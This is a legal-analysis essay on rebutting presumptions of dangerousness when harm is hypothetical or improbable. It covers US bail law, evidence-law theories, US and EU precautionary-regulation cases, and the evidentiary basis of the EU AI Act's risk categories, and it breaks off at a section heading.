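# Rebutting legal presumptions of dangerousness when the harm is hypothetical or improbable

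## What a legal presumption of dangerousness does

A legal presumption requires a court or agency that has found one fact (the basic fact) to treat a second (the presumed fact) as true without further proof. If a sender proves that she addressed, stamped and posted a letter, a court will presume that it arrived. In a presumption of dangerousness, the presumed fact is that a person, product or activity is dangerous, and the affected party must show otherwise. United States bail law contains such a presumption for people facing serious drug charges. The European Union's AI Act bases a related presumption on the amount of computation used to train an AI model.

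Legislatures write such rules when they believe that danger is common in some class of cases but hard to prove in any single one, and also when they fear treating something dangerous as safe (a false negative) more than treating something safe as dangerous (a false positive). Presuming danger reduces false negatives but increases false positives. How much it increases them depends on what the affected party may offer in rebuttal and how strong the rebuttal must be. A defendant can point to a steady job and a clean record, but it is much less clear what anyone could point to when the feared event has never happened, or when both sides agree that it almost certainly will not.

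### Burdens and standards of proof

The phrase "burden of proof" covers two duties. The burden of production is the duty to put forward some evidence on a point. The burden of persuasion is the duty to convince the decision-maker to the required standard, and whoever bears it loses if the evidence is even. A presumption always moves the burden of production. Whether it also moves the burden of persuasion is a separate choice, and the outcome of many cases has depended on it.

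The burden of producing evidence is the lighter duty. Under the Idaho Supreme Court's *Idaho Rules of Evidence Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, a party meets it with evidence that would let reasonable minds conclude that the presumed fact does not exist. If the party offers no such evidence, the court must deem the presumed fact proved. The drafters' comment in the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes' *Rule 301. Presumptions in General in Civil Actions and Proceedings* describes a presumption as a procedural device that satisfies the burden of producing evidence. The party who benefits from it must prove the basic fact but, for the moment, nothing else.

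The standard of proof is how convinced the decision-maker must be. Probable cause, which police need to make an arrest and a grand jury needs to indict, is a reasonable ground for belief, well short of proof. A preponderance of the evidence means more likely than not. Clear and convincing evidence is a higher standard with no agreed numerical threshold, and proof beyond a reasonable doubt, the standard for a criminal conviction, is higher still. One hearing can involve several of these standards. In the federal bail case *United States v. Iglesias-Benitez* (1992), the government needed clear and convincing evidence to establish dangerousness but only a preponderance to establish a risk of flight, and probable cause was enough to trigger the presumption.

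Suppose, for illustration, that "clear and convincing" means 75 percent. If the government must prove that the defendant is dangerous, it wins only when the judge puts the probability of danger at 75 percent or more. If the defendant had to prove by the same standard that he is safe, he would win only when the judge put that probability at 25 percent or less. For any estimate between 25 and 75 percent, the side that bears the burden loses.

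All of this concerns rebuttable presumptions, which the affected party may defeat with evidence, rather than conclusive presumptions, which no evidence may defeat. The North Dakota Courts, in their commentary on the state's evidence rules, say that conclusive presumptions are "not presumptions at all" but statements of substantive law. If a statute conclusively presumes that every dog of some breed is dangerous, an owner cannot avoid the rule by proving that her own dog is safe. The Constitution puts some limits on legislatures' use of conclusive presumptions.

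### Thayer, Morgan and Rule 301

Legal scholars have disagreed about what happens to a rebuttable presumption once the affected party has answered it. James Bradley Thayer, a Harvard evidence scholar of the late nineteenth century, held that a presumption only forces the other side to produce evidence. Once contrary evidence is in, the presumption disappears, and the judge or jury decides as though it had never existed. Lawyers nicknamed this the "bursting bubble". Edmund Morgan, who wrote on the subject from the 1930s, argued that the presumption should shift the burden of persuasion, so that the affected party has to prove the presumed fact false and loses if the evidence is evenly balanced.

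If the addressee of the posted letter testifies that it never came, the presumption disappears under Thayer's theory. The sender can still argue that posted letters usually arrive, but only as an ordinary inference, and she must convince the court. Under Morgan's theory, the addressee must convince the court that the letter did not arrive.

American jurisdictions have split. The North Dakota Courts follow Morgan, and their commentary justifies the stronger effect by the important social considerations behind presumptions. The Supreme Court's advisory committee, the House of Representatives and the Senate each favored a different effect for the federal courts, and the Senate's version, which was close to Thayer's, prevailed in 1975. Under the current *Rule 301. Presumptions in Civil Cases Generally*, the party facing a presumption "has the burden of producing evidence to rebut" it, but the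 burden of persuasion stays with whoever had it originally, which rejects Morgan's approach. According to the treatise chapter *§ 5.01 Introduction*, the rule creates no presumptions of its own and doesn't define "presumption", and the federal rules contain nothing on presumptions in criminal cases. Courts have had to work out the effect of criminal presumptions statute by statute.

### The presumption for pretrial detention

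Federal bail law is the best-documented American case. Until 1984, a federal judge could detain a defendant before trial for flight risk but not for danger. The Bail Reform Act of 1984 added danger as a ground for detention and created two presumptions. Release is still the default in the current text, published in the U.S. Government Publishing Office's *Release and Detention Pending Judicial Proceedings* (2024). The judge must release the defendant on the least restrictive conditions that will reasonably assure the defendant's appearance in court and the safety of others, and may order detention only on finding that no condition or combination of conditions will do so.

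The presumption in section 3142(e)(2) covers defendants previously convicted of a serious offense committed while on pretrial release, if no more than five years have passed since that conviction or the end of the resulting prison term. Austin, in *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates* (2017), put such defendants at under 3 percent of federal cases. The presumption in section 3142(e)(3) matters far more. It applies when there is probable cause to believe that the defendant committed a listed offense. The list includes drug crimes with a maximum sentence of ten years or more, certain firearm and terrorism offenses, human trafficking with a maximum of twenty years or more, and many crimes against children. The judge must then presume, "subject to rebuttal by the person", that no conditions of release would be enough.

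An indictment supplies the probable cause, as the First Circuit, a federal appeals court in Boston, confirmed in United States v. Rebollo-Andino (2009). The presumption can therefore be in place before the defense speaks. The basic fact concerns something the defendant probably did, while the presumed fact is a prediction about what he would do under supervision.

The influential ruling on what a defendant must produce to rebut the presumption is the First Circuit's *United States v. Jessup* (1985), which Stephen Breyer wrote before he joined the Supreme Court. Drug enforcement agents had arrested Jessup over a two-kilogram cocaine sale. He had lived in Massachusetts for two years, had no relatives there and had been out of work for six months. In his favor, he had a fiancée in the state and a job offer from his codefendant's brother, and the record before the magistrate showed no earlier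 convictions. The magistrate found that Jessup had not rebutted the presumption and ordered him detained on grounds of both flight and danger, but the appeals court ruled only on flight.

The government argued that the presumption shifted the burden of persuasion. Breyer disagreed, partly because detention is too severe a restriction to impose based on an ambiguous text when the evidence is indeterminate. He also noted that Congress had expressly required "clear and convincing evidence" from the person seeking release in a neighboring section on defendants already convicted, which showed that it knew how to shift the burden and had not done so here.

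The government's better argument was that the presumption would do almost nothing if it moved only the burden of production and disappeared once the defendant met it, since any defendant can find some reason to call himself a good risk. Breyer agreed and took a middle position, which the House Judiciary Committee had earlier proposed for Rule 301 without success. The defendant must produce some evidence, but the presumption then remains one of the factors that the judge weighs under section 3142(g), along with others such as family ties, criminal history and the strength of the prosecution's evidence. The judge still considers that Congress studied drug defendants as a class and found a special risk of flight. The less a defendant resembles the wealthy trafficker with foreign contacts whom Congress had in mind, the less that finding should count.

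Jessup's strongest objection was that nobody claimed drug defendants were more likely than not to flee. The First Circuit did not dispute this. It held that the link between basic fact and presumed fact can be weaker at a preliminary hearing than at a criminal trial, and that Congress had a substantial basis for its finding. That basis included figures from ten districts, where drug offenses made up about one-sixth of the crimes charged but drug offenders made up about half of the bail jumpers. If shares of charges stand in for shares of people released, drug defendants jumped bail at about five times the rate of everyone else. If 2 percent of other defendants fled, 10 percent of drug defendants would have fled and the other 90 percent would have come back to court. The *Jessup* presumption can therefore be right that drug defendants are more likely to flee as a group and still be wrong about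 most of them.

Later courts applied the middle position to danger as well. *U.S. v. Hare*, from another federal appeals court, counts the risk of continued drug dealing as a danger to the community and follows the First Circuit in holding that the presumption still counts after rebuttal. Under *United States v. Pubill Rivera* (1992), the defendant must produce "some evidence" that what is true in general is not true of him. This burden of production is easy to meet, but the presumption may still weigh heavily against a defendant who meets it. In *United States v. Rebollo-Andino*, the defendant had produced no evidence, and the judges added that even if he had, the presumption would still have carried significant weight because his case resembled the one Congress had imagined.

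The Supreme Court approved detention for dangerousness two years after *Jessup*, in *U.S. v. Salerno* (1987). Two men charged with 35 acts of racketeering argued that the Act was unconstitutional on its face, and lost by six votes to three. Chief Justice Rehnquist's opinion relied on the requirement that the government prove "an identified and articulable threat to an individual or the community" by clear and convincing evidence. *U.S. v. Salerno* (2013), Gillman, Graber and Whittington's abridged edition of the case, quotes a brief in which an association of defense lawyers argued that a general threat of further crime was "too speculative" to outweigh a defendant's liberty. The majority did not go that far, but its wording does require a threat that someone can name and tie to the defendant.

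A charge alone does neither, which is roughly what troubled the dissenters. Justice Marshall imagined Congress reasonably finding that unemployed people commit a large share of violent crime, and therefore imposing a night curfew on all of them. He thought the majority's reasoning would permit it. Justice Stevens was more willing to allow detention in an extreme case, where it was a "virtual certainty" that the person would otherwise kill. But he would have given a pending indictment no weight as evidence of danger. On that view, section 3142(e)(3) would lose the basic fact that triggers its presumption.

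### What happened to low-risk defendants

For three decades nobody measured the effect of these presumptions. Austin, a federal pretrial services official, was the first to try, using every federal pretrial case from fiscal years 2005 to 2015. She excluded defendants without legal immigration status, whom judges detain for other reasons, which left 568,195 people. The charge-based presumption applied to 42 to 45 percent of cases each year and to 93 percent of drug cases.

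In *The Presumption for Detention Statute's Relationship to Release Rates Revisited* (2024), Austin, Valdez Hoffer and Lowenkamp repeated the analysis on 345,844 defendants from fiscal years 2016 to 2022. Both studies used the Pretrial Risk Assessment, an actuarial tool that sorts defendants into five risk categories based on a short set of questions. The table gives the later study's results in percent. The rearrest and failure-to-appear figures cover released defendants only.

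| Risk category | Release rate: no presumption | Release rate: presumption | Rearrest: no presumption | Rearrest: presumption | Failure to appear: no presumption | Failure to appear: presumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (lowest) | 86.3 | 63.8 | 2.7 | 3.4 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| 2 | 70.9 | 55.0 | 6.3 | 5.5 | 2.1 | 2.5 |
| 3 | 48.9 | 42.9 | 11.2 | 8.9 | 3.9 | 4.4 |
| 4 | 27.0 | 26.4 | 16.4 | 13.0 | 5.3 | 5.5 |
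| 5 (highest) | 13.8 | 15.5 | 18.7 | 16.3 | 6.1 | 5.4 |

The presumption is associated with a large difference in release among the safest defendants and no significant difference among the riskiest. This would make sense if judges would have detained most high-risk defendants anyway, so that the presumption mainly affects low-risk ones. Behavior on release does not explain the gap. Rearrest rates in the lowest risk category differ by 0.7 points, which is a weak justification for a 22-point gap in release. Austin and colleagues report this as no difference, using a strict significance threshold of one in a thousand, though a simple comparison of the two rates would pass the usual 5 percent test. Rearrest for violent offenses was 0.4 percent in both groups.

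The comparison is limited because nobody can observe what detained defendants would have done if released. If judges released only the most promising defendants in presumption cases, those they detained might have done worse. The study's regressions control for risk score, age, district and other factors, and again show no significant increase in rearrest or failure to appear, but they too are based on defendants whom judges chose to release.

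Austin and colleagues go further and attribute the fall in federal release rates, from 76 percent in 1983 to 29 percent in fiscal year 2024, almost directly to the 1984 Act and its charge-based presumption. Their own figures fit that claim less well, because release also fell among lowest-risk defendants who are not subject to the presumption, from 94 percent in the first study to 86 percent in the second. Something else also increased detention, unless the presumption influenced decisions in cases it does not cover.

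Some evidence suggests that people give the presumption more force than the law does. Pretrial services officers, who advise judges on release, are instructed to ignore it. Yet in the lowest risk category, they recommended release for 94 percent of defendants not subject to the presumption and 67 percent of those subject to it, a wider gap than in the judges' own decisions. Austin's 2017 article stated that a defendant must overcome the presumption by clear and convincing evidence. The 2024 article withdraws this as an error, because the government keeps the burden of persuasion throughout. On the illustrative numbers used earlier, the mistaken standard would let the government win every case in which the probability of dangerousness is between 25 and 75 percent. Busy courts have probably made the same mistake, given that a specialist made it in the federal probation service's own journal.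 A contributor to the Volokh Conspiracy, a law blog at Reason, has argued that judges must never treat the presumption as a mandate for detention. The federal judiciary's Criminal Law Committee endorsed a narrower presumption in 2017, but Congress had not passed the amendment by September 2024.

### Unobserved, low-probability and hypothetical harm

Bail is a relatively easy setting because the feared events happen often enough to count. Many other presumptions of danger concern events with no such record. Three terms help distinguish these cases.

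An *unobserved harm* is one that has not yet happened. A *low-probability harm* is one that someone has estimated to be improbable. A *hypothetical harm* is one that someone has described but that has no observed cases and no supported estimate of its probability. A harm can be both unobserved and low-probability. For example, engineers can calculate a small probability of meltdown for a new reactor design from the failure rates of its pumps and valves, even if no reactor of that design has ever melted down. A fatal airline crash is a low-probability harm that people have observed many times. A catastrophe caused by a kind of machine that nobody has built is hypothetical until someone finds a defensible way to estimate its probability.

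The main question, then, is whether showing that a harm is only hypothetical, or very improbable, rebuts a presumption that it is a danger.

When a harm is improbable, whether evidence of low risk can rebut the presumption depends largely on how the law words the presumed fact. The bail statute presumes that no conditions would "reasonably assure" safety, so a defendant from a group with a 3.4 percent rearrest rate has a good argument that ordinary supervision would. Judges still held more than a third of the lowest-risk defendants in presumption cases, but this doesn't show that they heard the argument and rejected it, since only about 14 of the 94 federal districts put the risk score in the bail report. If a law instead presumed that a product is *capable* of causing a disaster, proof that disaster is unlikely would not rebut the presumption.

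When the harm is hypothetical, the affected party cannot meet even the burden of production just by pointing out that nobody has evidence of the harm, because the presumption excuses the other side from having any. If the party does produce evidence, such as a credible expert who thinks the danger unreal, and little other evidence exists, the outcome depends almost entirely on which theory of presumptions the court follows. Under Thayer's theory, the presumption vanishes, and a regulator with no evidence of its own loses. Under Morgan's, the affected party has to prove the danger unreal, and it will usually fail where neither side knows much.

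Under the *Jessup* approach, courts continue to weigh the legislature's general finding, and its weight depends on what the legislature knew when it made the finding. In 1984 Congress had testimony about traffickers who forfeited large bonds and fled, and a count of bail jumpers from ten districts. A legislature that presumes a hypothetical harm cannot have such a count, because the harm has not occurred.

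## How much evidence a presumption of danger needs before it can stand

Besides producing evidence against the presumed fact, an affected party can attack the presumption itself by arguing that the legislature or agency had too little reason to connect the basic fact with danger. This attack looks most promising when the harm is hypothetical, because the party doesn't have to prove that anything is safe, only that the legislature or agency was guessing when it wrote the rule.

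Courts differ widely in how much evidence they require to uphold a presumption of danger. American judges demand the most when the presumption helps convict someone of a crime, and much less when an agency wants to protect public health. European and international tribunals let governments act despite scientific uncertainty, but have refused to accept the mere possibility of harm as enough.

### The rational-connection test

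The mildest version of the test comes from *Mobile, Jackson & Kansas City Railroad v. Turnipseed* (1910). Mississippi presumed that a railroad had been negligent whenever one of its trains injured someone, and the U.S. Supreme Court upheld the rule. The justices required only "some rational connection" between the basic fact and the presumed fact, in a passage that the court in *Manning v. United States* later quoted. They added that a presumption must not stop a party from presenting a defense to the presumed fact.

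The test has more force in criminal cases. The leading decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Tot v. United States* (1943), on a federal law that barred people with convictions for violent crime from receiving guns shipped across state lines. The law presumed that any such person who possessed a gun had received it in interstate commerce after July 30, 1938, when the law took effect. In September 1938, Newark police found Frank Tot with a loaded pistol. The manufacturer had shipped it from Connecticut to Chicago in 1919. Tot testified that he bought it in 1933 or 1934, but a jury convicted him.

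The Court reversed. It held that a presumption fails if the inference from the proved fact to the presumed fact is arbitrary "because of lack of connection between the two in common experience". Possessing a pistol in 1938 is weak evidence of how or when someone got it. The government had argued that most states required dealers or owners to record gun purchases, so an unrecorded gun had probably come from another state. The justices pointed out that some states had no such laws, that people also acquire guns illegally, and that the gun might have crossed the state line years earlier.

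The government also argued that the presumption was convenient, since Tot knew better than anyone where his pistol came from. The Court objected that defendants usually know more about the facts than prosecutors do, so the same reasoning would let a legislature presume every element of a crime from the indictment alone. Convenience can support a presumption only when the inference is already reasonable and having to rebut it would not be unfair to the defendant. Regulators often defend shifting the burden to companies by saying that companies know their own products best. That is a fair reason to ask a company to produce what it knows, but it does not show that the product is dangerous. The company may also know no more than the regulator about a harm that has never happened.

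In *Leary v. United States* (1969), the U.S. Supreme Court moved the "rational connection" test closer to a numerical threshold. Customs officers at Laredo, Texas, had found marijuana in a car driven by the psychologist Timothy Leary. Federal law let a jury infer from possession alone that the drug had entered the country illegally and that the possessor knew it. Justice Harlan wrote that a criminal presumption is unconstitutional unless a court can say "with substantial assurance" that the presumed fact is more likely than not to follow from the proved one.

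Congress had left little evidence on the question of knowledge, so Harlan looked for data. The evidence on importation was fairly good. The head of the federal narcotics bureau had put the Mexican share of federal seizures at 90 percent, and 79 percent of the marijuana seized between 1962 and 1967 had turned up at ports and borders. Harlan then listed five ways a possessor might learn that his marijuana was foreign, such as smuggling it himself or recognizing the packaging, but found no good reason to think that most possessors had learned it in any of these ways. The Court struck down the presumption of knowledge and left the presumption of importation undecided. A year later, in *Turner v. United States*, it upheld a similar inference about heroin because virtually all heroin in the country came from abroad.

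In *Leary* the Court gave Congress's judgment heavy weight and consulted outside sources in an effort to save the presumption, but the presumption failed because there was too little evidence to support it. In a criminal trial, then, a lack of evidence for a presumption counts against the government. A footnote adds that someone may challenge a law based on a legislative finding of fact on the ground that the facts no longer exist, so a presumption that was sound when enacted can later become unsound.

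On a literal reading, no hypothetical harm could pass these tests, because there is no common experience of an event that has never occurred, and nobody can say with substantial assurance that it is more likely than not. Many observed harms would fail too. The bail presumption survived in *Jessup* largely because the First Circuit accepted a weaker link at a preliminary hearing. Outside criminal trials, the *Leary* standard is therefore mostly useful as a contrast. In *County Court of Ulster County v. Allen*, the Court wrote that the validity of presumptions varies from case to case with the strength of the connection.

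A legislature can also do without the presumption. In *Tot*, the government argued that because Congress could have banned people with violent records from having guns at all, it could also do something milder. The Court answered that Congress had not chosen to pass such a ban. Where a legislature does have the power to regulate a whole class directly, a successful challenge to the presumption may only lead it to impose a flat rule.

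### Regulation before anyone has proved harm

Public health agencies, by contrast, usually have no presumption to rely on and must show that a substance "endangers" people before they may restrict it. If courts require less evidence for that finding, a more hypothetical danger can meet the legal standard.

The Eighth Circuit, a federal appeals court, decided the first major case, *Reserve Mining Company v. EPA*, in 1975. The company dumped about 67,000 tons of iron-ore waste a day into Lake Superior, which supplied drinking water to Duluth, Minnesota. The waste contained fibers resembling asbestos. Asbestos had killed workers who inhaled large amounts, but nobody had shown that swallowing small amounts in water caused cancer, and the fiber levels in the air near the plant were far below those in the workplaces doctors had studied. The judges acknowledged that they could not call harm more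 likely than not, but they held that the discharges endangered health because an accepted though unproven medical theory gave reasonable grounds for concern.

The trial judge had ordered the plant to close at once. The appeals court instead required the company to stop its discharges into the lake and control its air emissions, and gave it reasonable time to do so. Weak evidence of danger thus justified a slower and less disruptive measure. A court or agency that must either accept or reject a presumption can choose such an intermediate measure only if the duties that follow from the presumption can vary.

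A year later the D.C. Circuit (1976), the appeals court that hears many challenges to federal agencies, went further in *Ethyl Corporation v. Environmental Protection Agency*. The Clean Air Act allowed the agency to regulate fuel additives whose emissions "will endanger the public health or welfare". In 1973 the agency had found that lead from car exhaust presented a significant risk of harm and ordered refiners to gradually reduce the lead in gasoline. Lead is a known poison, but people also absorb it from food, paint and water, and no study had isolated the harm caused by lead from gasoline. The manufacturers argued that "will endanger" required proof of actual harm.

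They won before a panel of the D.C. Circuit, but the full court vacated that decision, reheard the case and upheld the rules. The majority read the provision as a precautionary law, under which regulation should come before the harm and preferably prevent it. On this view, danger depends on both probability and severity, so a smaller chance of a worse injury can be as dangerous as a larger chance of a milder one. The agency could also rely on many suggestive studies even if none was conclusive. The vote was five to four, and the Environmental Law Reporter's *Precautionary Controls* (1976) remarked on how deeply the two sides disagreed.

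The majority in *Ethyl* gave great deference to the agency's reading of "will endanger". Since *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), federal courts no longer defer in that way to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. But Congress amended the Clean Air Act in 1977 to cover pollution that "may reasonably be anticipated to endanger" health, so the substance of *Ethyl* no longer depends on deference.

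Asbestos had killed people and lead had poisoned them, so neither case concerned a purely hypothetical harm. The regulators were extrapolating from observed cases, and were uncertain whether the same harm occurred at lower doses or by another route. Under *Ethyl*'s trade-off between probability and severity, an extreme severity could make up for a tiny probability. But this helps a regulator who fears an unprecedented catastrophe only if someone can say roughly what the probability is. Otherwise any harm that is terrible enough would count as a danger just because of how it is described.

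### The Benzene case

In the late 1970s, the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), which regulates American workplaces, tried to use a presumption to avoid the problem of low-dose evidence. Under its policy on carcinogens, if a substance caused cancer at some dose (the basic fact), OSHA presumed that no dose was safe (the presumed fact) unless someone offered clear proof of a safe level. OSHA would then set the exposure limit as low as industry could feasibly achieve. In 1978 it applied the policy to benzene, a solvent and fuel ingredient, and cut the limit from 10 parts per million to 1.

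The evidence at high doses was strong. A study of two Ohio plants that made a film called Pliofilm had found at least five times the expected rate of leukemia among workers exposed in the 1940s. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Department, AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980) described the evidence at 10 parts per million as "sketchy at best". Justice Stevens observed that under OSHA's policy it was irrelevant whether any evidence pointed to a leukemia risk at that level, because what counted was the lack of evidence that there was no risk. OSHA had not asked for comments on whether a safe level existed because it believed that nobody could demonstrate one.

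Compliance would have cost about $266 million in equipment and around $200 million in the first year of operation, and would have reduced exposure for some 35,000 workers. The cost per worker ranged from about $1,400 in rubber manufacturing to $82,000 at the refineries that produced benzene.

The Court struck the limit down. Stevens's opinion held that OSHA must first find that a workplace poses a "significant risk" of harm, and that the agency bears the burden of showing that long-term exposure at the existing limit is at least more likely than not to pose such a risk. He gave two reasons that are relevant to presumptions generally. First, thousands of workplace substances were known or suspected carcinogens, so allowing a single high-dose result to trigger a presumption of danger would have given OSHA almost unlimited power over industry. Second, Congress had expressly required industry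 to prove safety in some other laws on toxic substances, but not in this one.

Justice Stevens rejected OSHA's objection that it would have to wait for workers to die. He wrote that the agency need not prove anything with scientific certainty and may rely on cautious assumptions as long as reputable scientists support them. He also did not require an exact probability. A one-in-a-billion chance of dying from cancer after a drink of chlorinated water would clearly be insignificant, he wrote, while a reasonable person might well consider a one-in-a-thousand chance of death from regularly inhaling gasoline vapor significant. These two examples have long been used as numerical thresholds, although only three of the nine justices joined that part of the opinion.

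The test involves two different probabilities. The risk itself can be small, even one in a thousand, but it must be more likely than not that the risk exists and is at least that large. A low-probability harm can therefore pass easily if the estimate is sound, while a hypothetical harm fails because nobody has an estimate of its probability to defend.

OSHA needed to do little more than use the industry's own figures. An industry witness had testified that, on the most cautious extrapolation, the existing limit would cause at most two deaths every six years among 30,000 workers. Over a 45-year career, with a stable workforce, that comes to 15 deaths, or one in 2,000 workers. This is an upper bound, but it is within a factor of two of Stevens's example of a risk that a reasonable person might act on. OSHA could have called the risk significant and explained why, but it rejected the calculation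 and relied on the presumption.

Four justices dissented. According to the Environmental Law Reporter's summary of the U.S. Supreme Court's *Industrial Union Dept. AFL-CIO v. American Petroleum Inst*, Justice Marshall would have upheld the limit because, in his view, the Act did not require a finding of significant risk. Later events gave his side some support. When unions petitioned over OSHA's handling of benzene in *In re United Steelworkers of America, AFL-CIO-CLC*, the D.C. Circuit called it undisputed that the chemical posed significant health risks. OSHA made the required finding and adopted the same limit of 1 part per million in 1987. By then, workers had spent nine more years under the old limit while the agency assembled a justification it could probably have offered in 1978.

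The *Benzene* decision interprets one statute. It stops an agency from creating a presumption of danger that Congress did not authorize, but Congress can still enact one itself. A presumption that a legislature enacted in plain words for a civil regulatory scheme would only have to pass the lenient 1910 test, which few presumptions fail.

### Precaution in European and international law

European courts approach these cases through the precautionary principle. Its best-known statement, in the Rio Declaration of 1992, is that where there are threats of serious or irreversible damage, a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures. As a rule of evidence, this could mean either that a regulator may act on less proof than usual or that whoever wants to do the risky thing must prove it safe. These readings differ much as the two burdens of proof do. Courts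 have generally accepted the first reading and rejected the second unless a law expressly provides for it.

The leading European Union case is *Pfizer Animal Health v Council* (T-13/99), decided in 2002. Farmers were feeding healthy animals low doses of an antibiotic, virginiamycin, to make them grow faster. Regulators feared that bacteria in the animals would become resistant and pass the resistance on to bacteria that infect people, which related medicines might then fail to treat. Nobody had shown that this had happened in patients. The EU's scientific committee on animal nutrition advised that the antibiotic posed no immediate risk to public health, but the Council of the EU withdrew the drug's authorization.

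The Court of First Instance ruled against Pfizer, the only producer, which had argued that the Council acted on speculation. The court agreed that a preventive measure cannot rest on a "purely hypothetical" approach to risk, meaning scientifically unverified conjecture, but it did not require conclusive proof that the risk was real. The data available at the time of the decision had to adequately support the existence of the risk. In the court's view they did, since scientists had identified a mechanism and had some experimental support for it. The Council could also depart from its own committee's advice if it gave reasons of comparable scientific quality.

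The test therefore excludes less than its wording suggests. An unobserved harm can qualify without a figure for its probability, but only if there is evidence for the steps that would lead to it. This standard is easier to meet than Stevens's "significant risk", which requires at least a rough sense of the risk's size.

*Of Hypothesis and Facts* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2022) contrasts two other judgments on how much evidence is needed. In *National Farmers' Union* (1998), on the export ban on British beef during the "mad cow" epidemic, the Court of Justice accepted that weak or statistically insufficient evidence can justify action when effective prevention requires it. In *Monsanto* (2011), on French restrictions on genetically modified maize, the court held that regulators without conclusive evidence of harm should use the best evidence available. Grozdanovski and De Cooman conclude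 that policy aims may be the main reason for regulating a risk but never the only one, so regulators must still gather and weigh evidence, however little there is.

International trade law draws a similar boundary. The World Trade Organization (WTO) lets its members restrict food imports to protect health if a risk assessment supports the restriction. In *EC-Hormones* (1998), the United States and Canada challenged a European ban on beef from cattle treated with growth hormones. The WTO's Appellate Body distinguished the risks that an assessment must address from "theoretical uncertainty", the doubt that always remains because science can never prove that a substance will never harm anyone, and which could not justify a ban. OSHA's presumption about carcinogens came close to relying on such doubt, since the agency required a proof of safety that it thought impossible.

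The Appellate Body did not require a minimum probability of harm, and it accepted that a government may follow a respected minority of scientists. Europe still lost because its studies dealt with the cancer risk of these hormones in general, while the presumed danger came from residues left in meat when farmers use the hormones to promote growth. The precautionary principle could not make up for the missing evidence, because the Appellate Body held that it does not override the treaty's requirement of a risk assessment.

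In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay* (2010), Argentina objected before the International Court of Justice to a large mill that Uruguay had authorized on the river between them. It argued that the precautionary approach in their treaty required Uruguay to prove that the mill would not cause significant environmental damage. The court accepted that precaution might be relevant to interpreting the treaty, but held that this did not reverse the burden of proof. Argentina had to establish the pollution it alleged and did not, although the court found that Uruguay had broken its duty to notify and consult. Anyone who wants precaution to shift the burden, as some now propose for advanced AI, has to write that shift into the legal text.

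### The evidence behind the EU AI Act

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act sorted AI systems into four levels of risk. It banned those with unacceptable risks and imposed detailed duties on "high-risk" systems, including those listed in an annex, such as systems used in hiring, border control and policing. In the terms used for presumptions, a system's listed purpose was the basic fact from which the proposal conclusively presumed high risk.

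Grozdanovski and De Cooman asked what evidence the Commission had for this scheme, and looked mainly at two public consultations. The first ran from February to June 2020 and followed a policy paper, the White Paper on AI. It drew 1,216 respondents (1,215 according to the Commission's final report) and had 60 questions, 42 of them with predefined answers. The White Paper had defined an application as high-risk if both the sector and the way it was used made significant risks likely. The main results, as percentages of respondents, were as follows.

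| Question in the 2020 consultation | Answer | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Is a new legal framework needed? | Yes | over 37 |
| | Existing law may have gaps | 29.19 |
| | Existing law is sufficient | 2.63 |
| Should new rules focus on high-risk systems? | Yes | 37.66 |
| | No | 27.22 |
| | Other opinion | 18.17 |
| Do you agree with the definition of "high-risk"? | Yes | 21.63 |
| | No | 4.52 |
| | Did not answer | 63.08 |

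The second consultation, on the Commission's early outline of policy options, drew 131 comments. By Grozdanovski and De Cooman's count, about 45 percent wanted mandatory rules only for high-risk systems, 26 percent thought nonbinding guidance was a good start, 13 percent preferred a combination of the two, and fewer than 5 percent saw no need for a new instrument. They report that in both consultations, respondents who addressed the point preferred separate rules for each sector to a single law for all sectors.

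They conclude that the Commission had largely chosen its approach before the consultations, which were secondary to it. Three features of the proposal lacked support in the evidence: the choice of a single law across sectors, the use of the White Paper's definition of high risk as its foundation, and the idea that the dangers of AI rise in four steps. They do not examine each annex entry, so their study does not show that any particular listed use is harmless.

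Some of the figures support the paper's argument less well than it suggests. Only 21.63 percent agreed with the definition of high risk, but fewer than 5 percent disagreed, so more than four in five of those who gave a plain yes or no said yes. The paper acknowledges that the focus on high-risk systems matched the responses. It relies on the Commission's summaries for the preference for sectoral rules in the first consultation, because its authors had no access to the roughly 450 written answers.

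A more basic problem with using consultations as the yardstick is that they record what companies, associations and citizens think about regulation. Even unanimous agreement would not have shown that hiring software harms applicants. In *Pfizer* the court asked for scientific data on a mechanism, and in *Benzene* the court asked for evidence of a risk at a given dose. The Commission had little such evidence, and acknowledged that robust and representative evidence of harm from AI was scarce. That admission damages the Act's claim to be based on evidence more than any mismatch with the survey results does.

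The best reply is that the Act regulates a different kind of risk from a rule about benzene. *Forget the Facts, Aim for the Rights!* (Grozdanovski and De Cooman, 2023) describes the risks the Act covers as threats of human rights violations, which are difficult to quantify, rather than measurable threats of physical harm. It traces the Act's design to the Union's values and existing legislation more than to facts about AI. Governments do not normally count instances of discrimination before they prohibit it. If software rejects job applicants because of their sex, it violates their rights whether this happens in one case in ten or one in ten thousand.

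This reply justifies protecting the right, but it doesn't show that a given kind of software is likely to violate it. Researchers can submit matched applications to test whether hiring systems tend to discriminate. The reply also doesn't apply to systems that control electricity or traffic, where the feared harm is physical. *Truly Risk-Based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (Ebers, 2024), written with support from the technology industry association CCIA Europe, draws on earlier scholarship to argue that rights violations cannot easily be ranked from trivial to serious. If Ebers is right, treating the Act as a law about rights weakens the case for sorting systems into four levels of risk.

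The final Act of 2024 met part of the criticism. Ebers notes that a provider whose system appears in the annex may now show and document that the system is not high-risk, which turns a conclusive presumption into a rebuttable one for many systems. When the Commission amends the list, it must consider how widely a system is used, how autonomously it operates and whether it has already caused harm. The Commission may also remove entries that no longer pose significant risks, which partly applies the idea in *Leary* that the factual basis for a presumption can stop being true. However, these criteria apply to changes to the list, and the Commission did not publish an explanation of how the original entries met them.

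During the negotiations, the legislators added a category for general-purpose AI models that had not been in the proposal. Ebers considers it inconsistent with a risk-based approach, which he thinks should regulate uses of a technology rather than the technology itself. The 2020 consultations do not directly support the new category, since they concerned an earlier scheme built around particular applications. For hiring or policing software, a defender of the Act can at least point to existing uses that researchers can examine. For the most serious harms feared from general-purpose models, the defender would need the kind of evidence that saved the ban in *Pfizer*, which here means evidence for the steps by which a model could cause a disaster that has not yet occurred.

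## Rebuttal by showing that the probability is small

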